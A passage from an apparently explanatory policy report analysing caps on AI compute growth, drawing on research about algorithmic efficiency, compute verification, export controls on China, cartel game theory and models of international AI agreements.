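|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 10.0 | 6 years |
| 1.9-fold | 2.57 | 4.18 | 19 months |
| 3-fold | 2.05 | 2.95 | 11 months |
| 4-fold | 1.81 | 2.49 | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 0.88 | 1.01 | 7 weeks |

A cap on physical compute doesn't account for gains in efficiency, just as a fishery's limit on days at sea doesn't account for boats becoming better at catching fish. Capping effective compute, as the training footprint in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* would allow, would include those gains. But with efficiency tripling every year, developers would have to cut the physical compute used in their largest runs by 47% a year to meet that target.

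### Whether slower compute growth slows the research

A defender of growth caps can reply that *a* would not stay the same, because researchers need compute for experiments and a cap might therefore slow algorithmic progress too. In the example above, if algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, the level would be reached after 5.1 years instead of 2.95. The cap would then cause a delay of about three years instead of eleven months.

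Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides the most direct evidence on this point. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the models they were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and estimated the speed of the hardware.

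Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of those nine still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory over many chips, needed hardware with about the speed of 50 H100s.

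Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, compute use grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 3.4). If the trend continues, the median such innovation will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research.

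A growth cap on single training runs would be far looser than that. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* allows 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028, sixteen times the projected median, even though the median covers all of a paper's experiments combined. A cap on installed compute could have more effect. If the chips available for research grew by 58% a year and a typical innovation needed 2.5 times as much compute each year, the number of innovations that a fixed share of chips could support would fall by about 37% a year.

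But researchers may be using more compute simply because they have it. Barnett found that experiments use more operations when more hardware is available, and expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments and stop failing ones sooner. They might also turn to innovations that take less compute to develop.

Other limits of the study point the opposite way. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work of testing an idea at scale. The catalogue does not cover closed laboratories' secret methods or innovations in post-training, and it counts every innovation equally, regardless of how much compute it saves. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that algorithmic progress would slow in step with compute, at least for caps as loose as the ones proposed, but it does not show that such caps would have no effect on that progress.

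### The OpenAI loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI released measurements of its progress, reporting how well its base models, which have only been pre-trained, predict text they have not seen (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. To calculate it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and a better model scores lower.

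In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They did the analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it. Depending on how one fits the trend, the ratio could be anywhere from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

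The reason for the break is uncertain. A forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, the break is a small example of the effect of compute overhang, since a developer that had been stuck for two years caught up within months.

The measurements may also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He adds that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can hide real progress. The test sample is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

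Techkoll reports that broader measures of capability show no similar break. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that improving at this can raise test scores while loss barely changes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, and the two companies used different test data.

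OpenAI's chart does not include training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs, which a growth cap would have restricted, and how much came from better methods, which it would not have. The sevenfold figure is a change in how fast loss falls, so it would be a mistake to use it in the delay formula as a rate of algorithmic progress.

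### What a count of one training run misses

Pachocki suggested that developers set common limits based on loss, and that each developer cross a limit only after reaching a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss limit would account for improvements in pretraining algorithms. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

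According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic objects that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A FLOP limit can avoid the first problem by counting reinforcement learning as training. The second problem applies to any cap on compute.

Developers also have some room to improve performance without using more training compute. According to Patel and Han, they train frontier models on far more data than is efficient for the models' size, by up to a factor of 100, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Under a cap, they could train larger models on less data, though these models would cost more to run.

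Generating training data can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. If a developer generates all of a model's training data with a model ten times as large, the larger model uses about 20 operations for every six in the training run. Counting only the training run would then leave out more than three quarters of the total compute.

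Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also complicates the measurement of training compute. The stronger model may have taken a hundred times as much compute to train, and someone else may have paid for it. *Keep the Future Human* would add that compute to the distilled model's count. This is sensible within one company but hard to apply when a developer secretly collects outputs from a rival's public service.

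Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model after training. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run, according to *The Closing Window*, and some models do better when they run for longer. Installed compute is also a poor measure of growth in inference capacity. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A cap on FLOP/s would not limit that extra growth.

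A developer could also split a run across several sites, each small enough to avoid monitoring. *The Closing Window* lists some responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips anyone may hold without monitoring, or ask internet providers to look for the data traffic such training produces. Competent evaders might disguise the traffic, and a lower chip limit would put many more harmless users under inspection.

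### Counting chips and data centres

New chips are the easiest to count because few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check that it arrives at a declared data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and governments may not want foreign inspectors in military data centres. Even a country that has declared all its chips still has to convince its rivals that it has no others.

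Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Barnett mentions on-chip devices that count operations or verify the chip's location. If the parties do not trust such devices, *The Closing Window* suggests they could give each other full access to see what the chips run or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Switching them off fits a moratorium better than a growth cap, which is meant to let the chips keep working.

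The share of chips that inspectors could trace depends on their powers. Company accounts show most sales, but not where the chips went. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used public information and identified systems containing only an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity. Inspectors with legal access should find much more, because the vast majority of computing power is concentrated in relatively few large data centres, according to *The Closing Window*.

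Even a small share of untraced chips could matter. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came to about two million H100-equivalents. If 1% of them went missing, those 20,000 could repeat GPT-4's training in a little over two weeks at full speed, though a run the size of the largest in 2025 would take about nine months. Verification therefore works best when a cap permits far more compute than a hidden stock of chips could supply. A growth cap that starts from today's frontier meets this condition better than a ceiling at the 2022 level.

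### China under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so China is the closest example we have of AI development with constrained compute. China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022, a gap of 0.86 OOM. If effective compute grows by 0.98 OOM a year, as in the example above, it grows by that much in ten and a half months. Chinese developers could therefore be less than a year behind with a seventh of the compute, so a short lag would not show that compute is unimportant.

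Chinese developers have also contributed to the algorithms. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, although companies tend to cite their own work. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware for it.

Scarce compute has also not kept Chinese models from becoming dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

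A worldwide growth cap might still cause more delay than the export controls on China have. Chinese developers can learn from advances made elsewhere through published research, open models and distillation, but a cap on everyone would slow those advances too. Export controls also do not set a growth rate. China can build its own chips, smuggling makes its true stock uncertain, and the US government has changed the rules several times. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

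China never agreed to the controls and has strong reasons to get around them. Its response is good evidence of what developers can do with less compute, but poor evidence of whether countries would keep to a limit they had accepted in exchange for the same restraint from rivals.

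## Game theory of keeping to a growth limit

There is no world government to force the United States or China to obey a growth cap, so each would have to prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it. Cartel members face the same problem. They all profit from high prices, but each could earn more for a while by undercutting the others, and no court will enforce their agreement. Economists analyse this as a repeated game, in which the same parties choose every year and can respond to each other's past choices. A party complies if the future benefits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain.

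### When compliance pays

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues consider firms that make the same product at the same cost. While the firms cooperate, they share a yearly profit π equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of π for one year. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

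The result depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. At an interest rate of 5%, δ is about 0.95. If there are n firms and the profit grows by a fraction g each year, complying is worth

(π/n)·[1 + δ(1+g) + δ²(1+g)² + …] = (π/n) / (1 − δ(1+g))

and cheating is worth π. Complying is at least as good when

δ(1+g) ≥ 1 − 1/n

Here g is the growth of the benefits from cooperation, not a rate in OOMs. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the effects of n and g separately, and this condition combines them. If δ(1+g) is 1 or more, the sum on the left is infinite and complying is always better than defecting.

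| Number of parties | Lowest δ without growth | With 10% growth | With 58% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Compliance is harder with five parties because each has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others.

δ depends on both how much the parties value future benefits and the chance that the agreement survives unrelated events, such as a change of government. Most governments and companies value next year's benefits at more than 80% of this year's, which would pass the test if the agreement were certain to survive. But if its chance of surviving is 70% a year and the interest rate is 5%, δ falls to about 0.67. Two parties would then still comply without growth in the benefits, but five would cheat unless the benefits grew quickly.

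This is an argument for a growth cap over a ceiling, because parties that expect to gain more each year have more to lose if the agreement breaks down. However, 58% more compute may not bring 58% more benefit. The model also assumes that cheating destroys all future profit, but AI developers would still earn money in a race. If each party earned half as much after a breakdown as under the agreement, δ(1+g) would have to be at least 0.67 for two parties and 0.89 for five.

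Unequal shares make compliance harder for the smaller party. Ivaldi and colleagues show that, without growth, a firm with market share s complies only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s. If the United States and China divided the benefits seven to one, the same ratio as the AI compute they have received since 2022, China would need a δ of at least 0.875. An own-history cap would preserve that ratio and so keep China's temptation to cheat high. The formula probably overstates this temptation, because a country with an eighth of the chips could not take the whole market in a year.

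Slow detection also makes the condition harder to meet. If a cheater keeps its gains for T years before the others respond, the condition becomes (δ(1+g))^T ≥ 1 − 1/n. With a three-year delay and no growth, two parties need a δ of at least 0.79, and five need at least 0.93.

Growth may also attract new firms, which reduce the future profits that existing firms protect by cooperating. In the two-firm model without growth, a 50% chance each year that an entrant wipes out that year's profits raises the required δ from 0.50 to 0.67. The way firms punish cheating also matters. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (2014) finds that with the most effective punishments, firms can cooperate more easily before a newcomer enters than afterwards.

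### When growth ends or fluctuates

Growing benefits help sustain cooperation only while the parties expect the growth to continue. Suppose everyone knows that the benefits will stop growing in 2035, and that δ is too low for cooperation without growth. Cooperation will then fail in 2035, so in 2034 the parties will have no future cooperation to protect and will cheat. The same reasoning applies to 2033 and every earlier year. A known expiry date for the cap itself has the same effect in this model, even if δ is high.

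An uncertain end date harms cooperation less than a fixed one. If growth continues each year with probability p, and cooperation fails once growth stops, the condition for cooperation becomes pδ(1+g) ≥ 1 − 1/n. With 58% growth and an 80% chance of another year, five parties need a δ of at least 0.63 instead of 0.51. This favours ending a cap when researchers reach some milestone, such as solving a safety problem, over ending it on a fixed date.

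Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, consider a cartel whose demand varies randomly over time. The gain from cheating depends on current demand, but the punishment depends on average future demand, so cheating is most tempting in a boom. The cartel's best response is to lower its price during booms until cheating is no longer profitable.

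In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, random swings in demand of 50% above and below average raise the required δ for two firms from 0.50 to 0.60. If good and bad years alternate predictably, the required δ is about 0.63, because firms at a peak know that a price war would start in a bad year and cost them less.

Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, allow firms' expectations to change over the business cycle. The gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, when a price war would cost them little future profit. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

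The parties would be most tempted to break a growth cap when a larger training run is very valuable now and they expect the benefits of cooperation to shrink. A research breakthrough could create both conditions. Rotemberg and Saloner's remedy would be to loosen the cap until cheating was no longer worthwhile, but a looser cap might also be most dangerous during a breakthrough.

In most of these models, a cheater can expand its sales at once. In *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006), firms must instead choose their capacity before they compete on price, and the cost of capacity affects how prices move over the demand cycle. The AI equivalent of spare capacity is compute overhang. A party with many idle or reassignable chips can cheat on a larger scale, so a cap that lets overhang build up makes cheating more tempting.

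### When the evidence is noisy

In the games described so far, every party can see who cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that see only the market price, which can fall because a rival overproduced or because demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period before cooperating again.

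In this model, punishments occur even though no firm cheats. The firms all understand that weak demand caused the low price, but they carry out the punishment anyway, because without it each would have a reason to overproduce. These price wars help hold the cartel together, though an outsider might mistake them for failed attempts to form one.

False alarms make future cooperation less valuable. In a simplified version from Ivaldi and colleagues, a false alarm occurs with probability μ each year, and two firms with discount factor δ can cooperate under the threat of a permanent price war only if δ(1−μ) is at least 1/2. For n parties with growth at rate g, the condition becomes δ(1+g)(1−μ) ≥ 1 − 1/n. If false alarms occur in one year out of five, two parties need a δ of at least 0.63 without growth, and five parties cannot cooperate without growth. Shorter punishments would reduce the losses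 from false alarms, but they would also be a weaker deterrent.

Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would have to work with noisy evidence. If they could estimate a training run's compute only to within a factor of two, a party could get 18 months ahead of a growth path of 58% a year without leaving clear proof. The quality of a rival's models would not be conclusive either. For example, outsiders could not tell how much of OpenAI's jump in pretraining progress in 2026 came from extra compute. A party that saw a rival make such a jump under a cap would have to decide whether to punish what might be a research success.

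### When one violation can win the race

The cartel analogy fails if a single violation can win the race, because the losers may then have no way to punish the winner. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in innovative markets. A firm that expects a drastic innovation to put it far ahead has less to gain from future collusion and less to fear from its rivals.

A small change to the model shows how serious this is. Suppose a cheater wins permanently with probability q and takes all the benefits from then on. If it fails, the others punish it as before. Writing x for δ(1+g), with x below 1, compliance pays only when

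q ≤ 1 − (1 − 1/n)/x

Each of n parties gets a 1/n share of the future by complying, or all of it with probability q by cheating. If x is 0.9, two parties comply only if q is at most 44%, and five only if it is at most 11%. Greater patience or faster growth raises these limits, but never above 1/n, because both also make the prize more valuable. An agreement therefore has to keep q low by detecting violations and responding before they become decisive.

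A shared danger can also deter cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Firms that "pace" advance exactly as fast as safety research, which resembles a growth cap set at that rate.

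A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises. Whether two firms can sustain pacing depends on how dangerous racing is. At low risk, they cannot, even if each sees everything the other does, because both are better off when both race than when both pace. At intermediate risk, pacing can last if each firm expects the other to race after a violation. But racing is also an equilibrium, so two firms that would both prefer to pace can get stuck in a race. At high risk, they can sustain pacing even if each could hide its progress for a long time.

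Hidden progress matters in the intermediate case. If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, a firm that races in secret for a year gains a lead equal to six months of racing. Its rival can start racing once it finds out, but cannot close the gap because both firms then move at the same top speed. Firms will therefore keep pacing only if the delay in detecting a secret race is below some maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator work inside the company.

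The firms in this model agree about the risk and neither can win outright, whereas real developers disagree about the risk, and one that believed it had solved the safety problem would have little reason to hold back. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a contest for a commercial prize and finds that the contest causes most of the racing in an illustrative scenario with three labs. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. Gan also expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed because it provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

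### The ratchet effect and saved allowances

A cap can also change what parties do while they stay within it. Planned economies have a problem called the ratchet effect. If a factory beats its target, the planners raise the target for next year, so the manager holds output back. A growth cap could similarly give developers a reason to hide more efficient algorithms if regulators tightened the cap whenever a developer reported one.

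A cap based on a developer's own past compute encourages it to grow as much as allowed each year, because it permanently loses any growth it does not use. If a developer under a 58% annual cap did not grow for two years, it could use only 1.58 times its old compute in the third, while a fixed limit rising 58% a year would allow almost four times.

A developer may therefore benefit from running some training that loses money. Suppose it expects to need its full allowance in three years. One extra unit of compute today raises its maximum then by 1.58³ = 3.9 units, as long as it grows at the full rate in between. If *v* is the value of an extra unit of allowance then and δ is 0.9, the extra unit today is worth an additional 0.9³ × 3.9*v*, or about 2.9*v*. The developer could accept a loss of up to that amount on today's training, minus any losses on the growth in between.

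The rule would also discourage useful restraint. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so a cap based on the latest run would have reduced its next allowance. A developer that stopped for two years to study a worrying model would also lose allowance. Basing the cap on the developer's largest run so far would prevent the allowance from shrinking, but the developer would still lose the growth it had not used.

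Letting developers save unused allowances would remove this penalty, but a developer that had not grown for four years could then increase its training compute almost tenfold at once. Such jumps would matter less if other developers had already trained models of that size and learned how they behave. But if every leading developer saved its allowance, the frontier could jump too. Rivals would have little time to prepare, and they could not punish a developer for using an allowance it legally held.

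An own-history cap does not prevent large jumps in effective compute either. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year and a developer trains nothing for two years, so its next run comes three years after its last. By then, algorithms will be 27 times as efficient. Effective compute could rise about 43-fold even without saved allowances, and about 106-fold with them.

Regulators could limit how fast developers use their saved growth allowance instead of letting it expire. For example, a developer below its permitted path could grow by up to 0.4 OOM a year (a factor of about 2.5), twice the normal rate. After two years without growth, it would need two years to catch up. Waiting would still delay the developer but would not leave it permanently behind.

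### A speed limit while the regulator learns

How fast a limit should rise depends partly on what people learn as it rises. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator and one firm that do not know whether using more of a technology would benefit or harm society. Both can learn by scaling the technology up or by waiting. Scaling up is risky because the firm cannot reverse it, while waiting delays any benefits.

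The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it may capture a large share of the gains if the technology succeeds or suffer less than the rest of society if it fails. The regulator can use taxes, fixed limits, limits that change over time, or combinations of these. It does not know what the firm has learned or exactly what the firm wants, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case outcome.

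The best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may scale up from one period to the next. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, using only its own information. It forbids the firm to exceed that level and lets it choose any lower level without tax or penalty. The limit can rise quickly after good news and stay where it is after bad news.

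In the worst case, the firm knows no more than the regulator and expands as fast as the limit allows, which gives society what the regulator could have achieved alone. If the firm goes slower, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to learn more soon. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any danger that makes it hold back is serious enough that society would want it to. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, on average, the firm's restraint never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own plan would.

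They also show that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only the speed limit both has the best worst-case guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to replace it later. This matters because a firm that expects a rule to change may alter its behaviour to influence the new one.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) finds that the best rule is an evolving limit on quantity. The later model adds learning that comes just from the passage of time, which gives the regulator a reason to spread growth out even when it will eventually allow a high level. The result also holds when waiting gives people time to reduce the harm, for instance through safety research.

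This supports limits on the pace of scaling, but not a fixed rate such as 58% a year, because a fixed schedule keeps rising even after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule is closer to a ceiling that the regulator revises whenever it learns something. It also differs from an own-history cap, because a firm that has held back may later scale up to the current limit without penalty.

The proof requires a single firm and perfect enforcement. With rivals, a firm that discovers a danger may keep going because it expects the others to continue, so the regulator can no longer count on the firm's restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

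## Models of AI agreements under which compute keeps growing

A country's response window is the time it has to detect and answer a violation before the violation becomes decisive. This window may shrink during an agreement if both sides keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause the development of more capable AI while their installed compute keeps growing.

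### How quickly a cheater catches up

In Gan's main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. Closing the last part of the gap depends mostly on the follower's own research.

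Suppose the leader stops and the follower secretly continues. If the follower's own research closes the gap by *a* a month and diffusion closes a share δ of whatever gap is left, an initial gap of G0 disappears after

T = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δG0/a)

months. When diffusion supplies about four fifths of the follower's initial progress, T is twice the original lag, so a follower six months behind needs a year. Gan bases both numbers on AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts China four to eight months behind and estimates that it would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

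The formula treats the follower's research speed as constant, but growing compute raises it. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, which is the same growth rate that Plan A's limit allows for chip production. Research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

A follower that cheats late in the pause therefore starts with the same gap as one that cheats early, but has more chips. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Taking ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though neither country has visibly gained on the other.

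### What deterrence costs

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0, the same as if both had raced.

Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and let w be the response window in months. A cheater escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

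3.2·e^(−mw) + 1.0·(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Rearranging gives mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a government that wanted a higher chance of catching it would need more monitoring.

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing to each country, but monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. At that level, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

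| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to the critical window at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept that much monitoring. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation can last only until month 10.9. Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so the model does not predict cooperation even when it is possible.

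In the example, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. The countries can also commit to the same safety research and verify it, which makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and extends it to month 25.5.

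All these dates depend on payoffs and risks that Gan assumed. The payoffs combine the values of survival and strategic control, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe. Gan set that chance at 10% if both countries comply and 40% if both race. Gan had no evidence for the values of survival and control and does not claim to estimate them.

The results are sensitive to these choices. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan simulates the risks and gets a catastrophe probability of 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. If the game uses those numbers, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race, so its threat to do so would not deter anyone. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating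 that the agreement fails almost immediately.

The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. The shrinking window is therefore a problem mainly if a temporary lead is itself dangerous, for example because a country could use it to attack.

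### What a growth cap adds

Between equally capable rivals, a cheater is ahead from the first day. Gan therefore asks how long a cheater needs to build a decisive lead, defined as the progress that a country developing at full speed makes in its first Δ months. Cooperation then lasts until month

d = (1/γ)·ln[(e^(γΔ) − 1)/(e^(γw) − 1)]

where w is now the critical window of 6.89 months and γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is half that of compute. With a decisive lead of 12 months and compute doubling every six, γ is 0.0578. The fraction in brackets is 1/0.489, its logarithm is 0.716, and dividing by γ gives month 12.4.

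The results for six-month doubling in the table below come from Gan. The other rows are new calculations that use the same formula, payoffs, cost of monitoring and square-root effect of compute on research.

| Installed compute doubles every | Growth per year | Response window after two years (months) | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4-fold | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 5.4 | 17.1 |
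| 12 months | 2-fold | 6.5 | 21.9 |
| 18 months | 1.6-fold | 7.9 | 31.4 |
| No growth | None | 12.0 | No expiry |

Slowing growth from about the present rate, a doubling every nine months, to 0.2 OOM a year would thus extend cooperation by about 14 months. The last date, month 31.4, applies only if the pause lasts more than 38 months, because a party that cheats then needs another 6.9 months to build a decisive lead. The pause in Gan's main example lasts 36 months, so it would end on schedule before the cheater had that lead.

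These calculations may understate the benefit of slower growth. The formula sets the decisive lead at the progress made in twelve months of full-speed work, which is smaller when compute grows slowly. If the lead is instead fixed at a year's progress with compute doubling every six months, cooperation lasts until about month 28 when compute doubles every 12 months and month 44 when it doubles every 18 months.

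The growth rate in the formula is the growth rate of installed compute. Limiting only training runs does not slow the clock, because both countries have already stopped training more capable models and a secret programme can take over chips that currently serve customers. If an agreement let training runs grow, the honest side could at least keep training more capable models, but the overhang a cheater could exploit would still widen whenever installed compute grew faster than the permitted runs.

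A growth cap does little for rivals whose window is already too short when the pause starts. At that point, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, no agreement could begin, whatever the later growth rate, but halving that cost would make one possible.

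This affects the choice between types of cap, because an own-history cap protects the leader's window, while a single path shortens it as the follower catches up in compute.

### The dry tinder objection

Chips that countries add during a pause would also speed up development if the agreement collapsed. Davidson makes this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, comparing the compute to dry wood that accumulates while people hold back a fire.

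Plan A mostly halts software progress from about 2030, just before AI could start rapidly improving itself, but lets hardware grow. Davidson calculates from the scenario's supplement that total compute rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Growth slows sharply after the first few years, to between 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast as without the deal, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks after a breakdown in 2033, or less than a day after one in 2040.

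By the same estimate, a stricter cap of 0.2 OOM a year from 2030 would still let installed compute grow fourfold by 2033 and a hundredfold by 2040. A breakdown in 2033 would speed up the explosion about 2.6 times, compared with 25 times under Plan A. Even a breakdown in 2040 would speed it up no more than one in 2033 under Plan A.

Some of the risk comes from software. Research is public under Plan A, so a cheater could immediately adopt every algorithm that governments had banned as too dangerous. Limiting chips would not prevent this, and over time more countries and companies would have enough chips and good enough algorithms to try.

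Davidson thinks this makes the pause less stable and its collapse more dangerous. If one secret project could reach superintelligence in a week, each government would have a reason to move first, for fear that a rival might. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion and the risk without a deal was only 10%, the deal could make things much worse by supplying the compute.

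The figure of 600 is probably too high. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps in research take time however many chips a developer has. If an experiment takes a week, more compute lets researchers run more experiments at once, but the first result still takes a week. To fit a year of progress into a day, a developer would have to find ways around nearly all such delays immediately. Even so, an explosion ten or twenty times as fast would leave governments very little time to react.

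A reviewer who largely endorses Plan A questions whether speed is the main danger. The reviewer expects the outcome to depend more on how well people understand alignment when the explosion begins, and the pause gives them years to study it. The developers, or the AIs themselves, might also choose not to go at full speed.

Gan's model includes a version of this reply. In the model, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been, and the danger of training a stronger model rises only in proportion to speed. On these assumptions, pausing is worthwhile despite the extra compute. This conclusion depends mainly on whether safety research during a pause would be that productive. Researchers might learn little about aligning superintelligence from the weaker systems available during a pause, and then more years of study would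 not make up for having only days to respond.

### Threatening to destroy the compute

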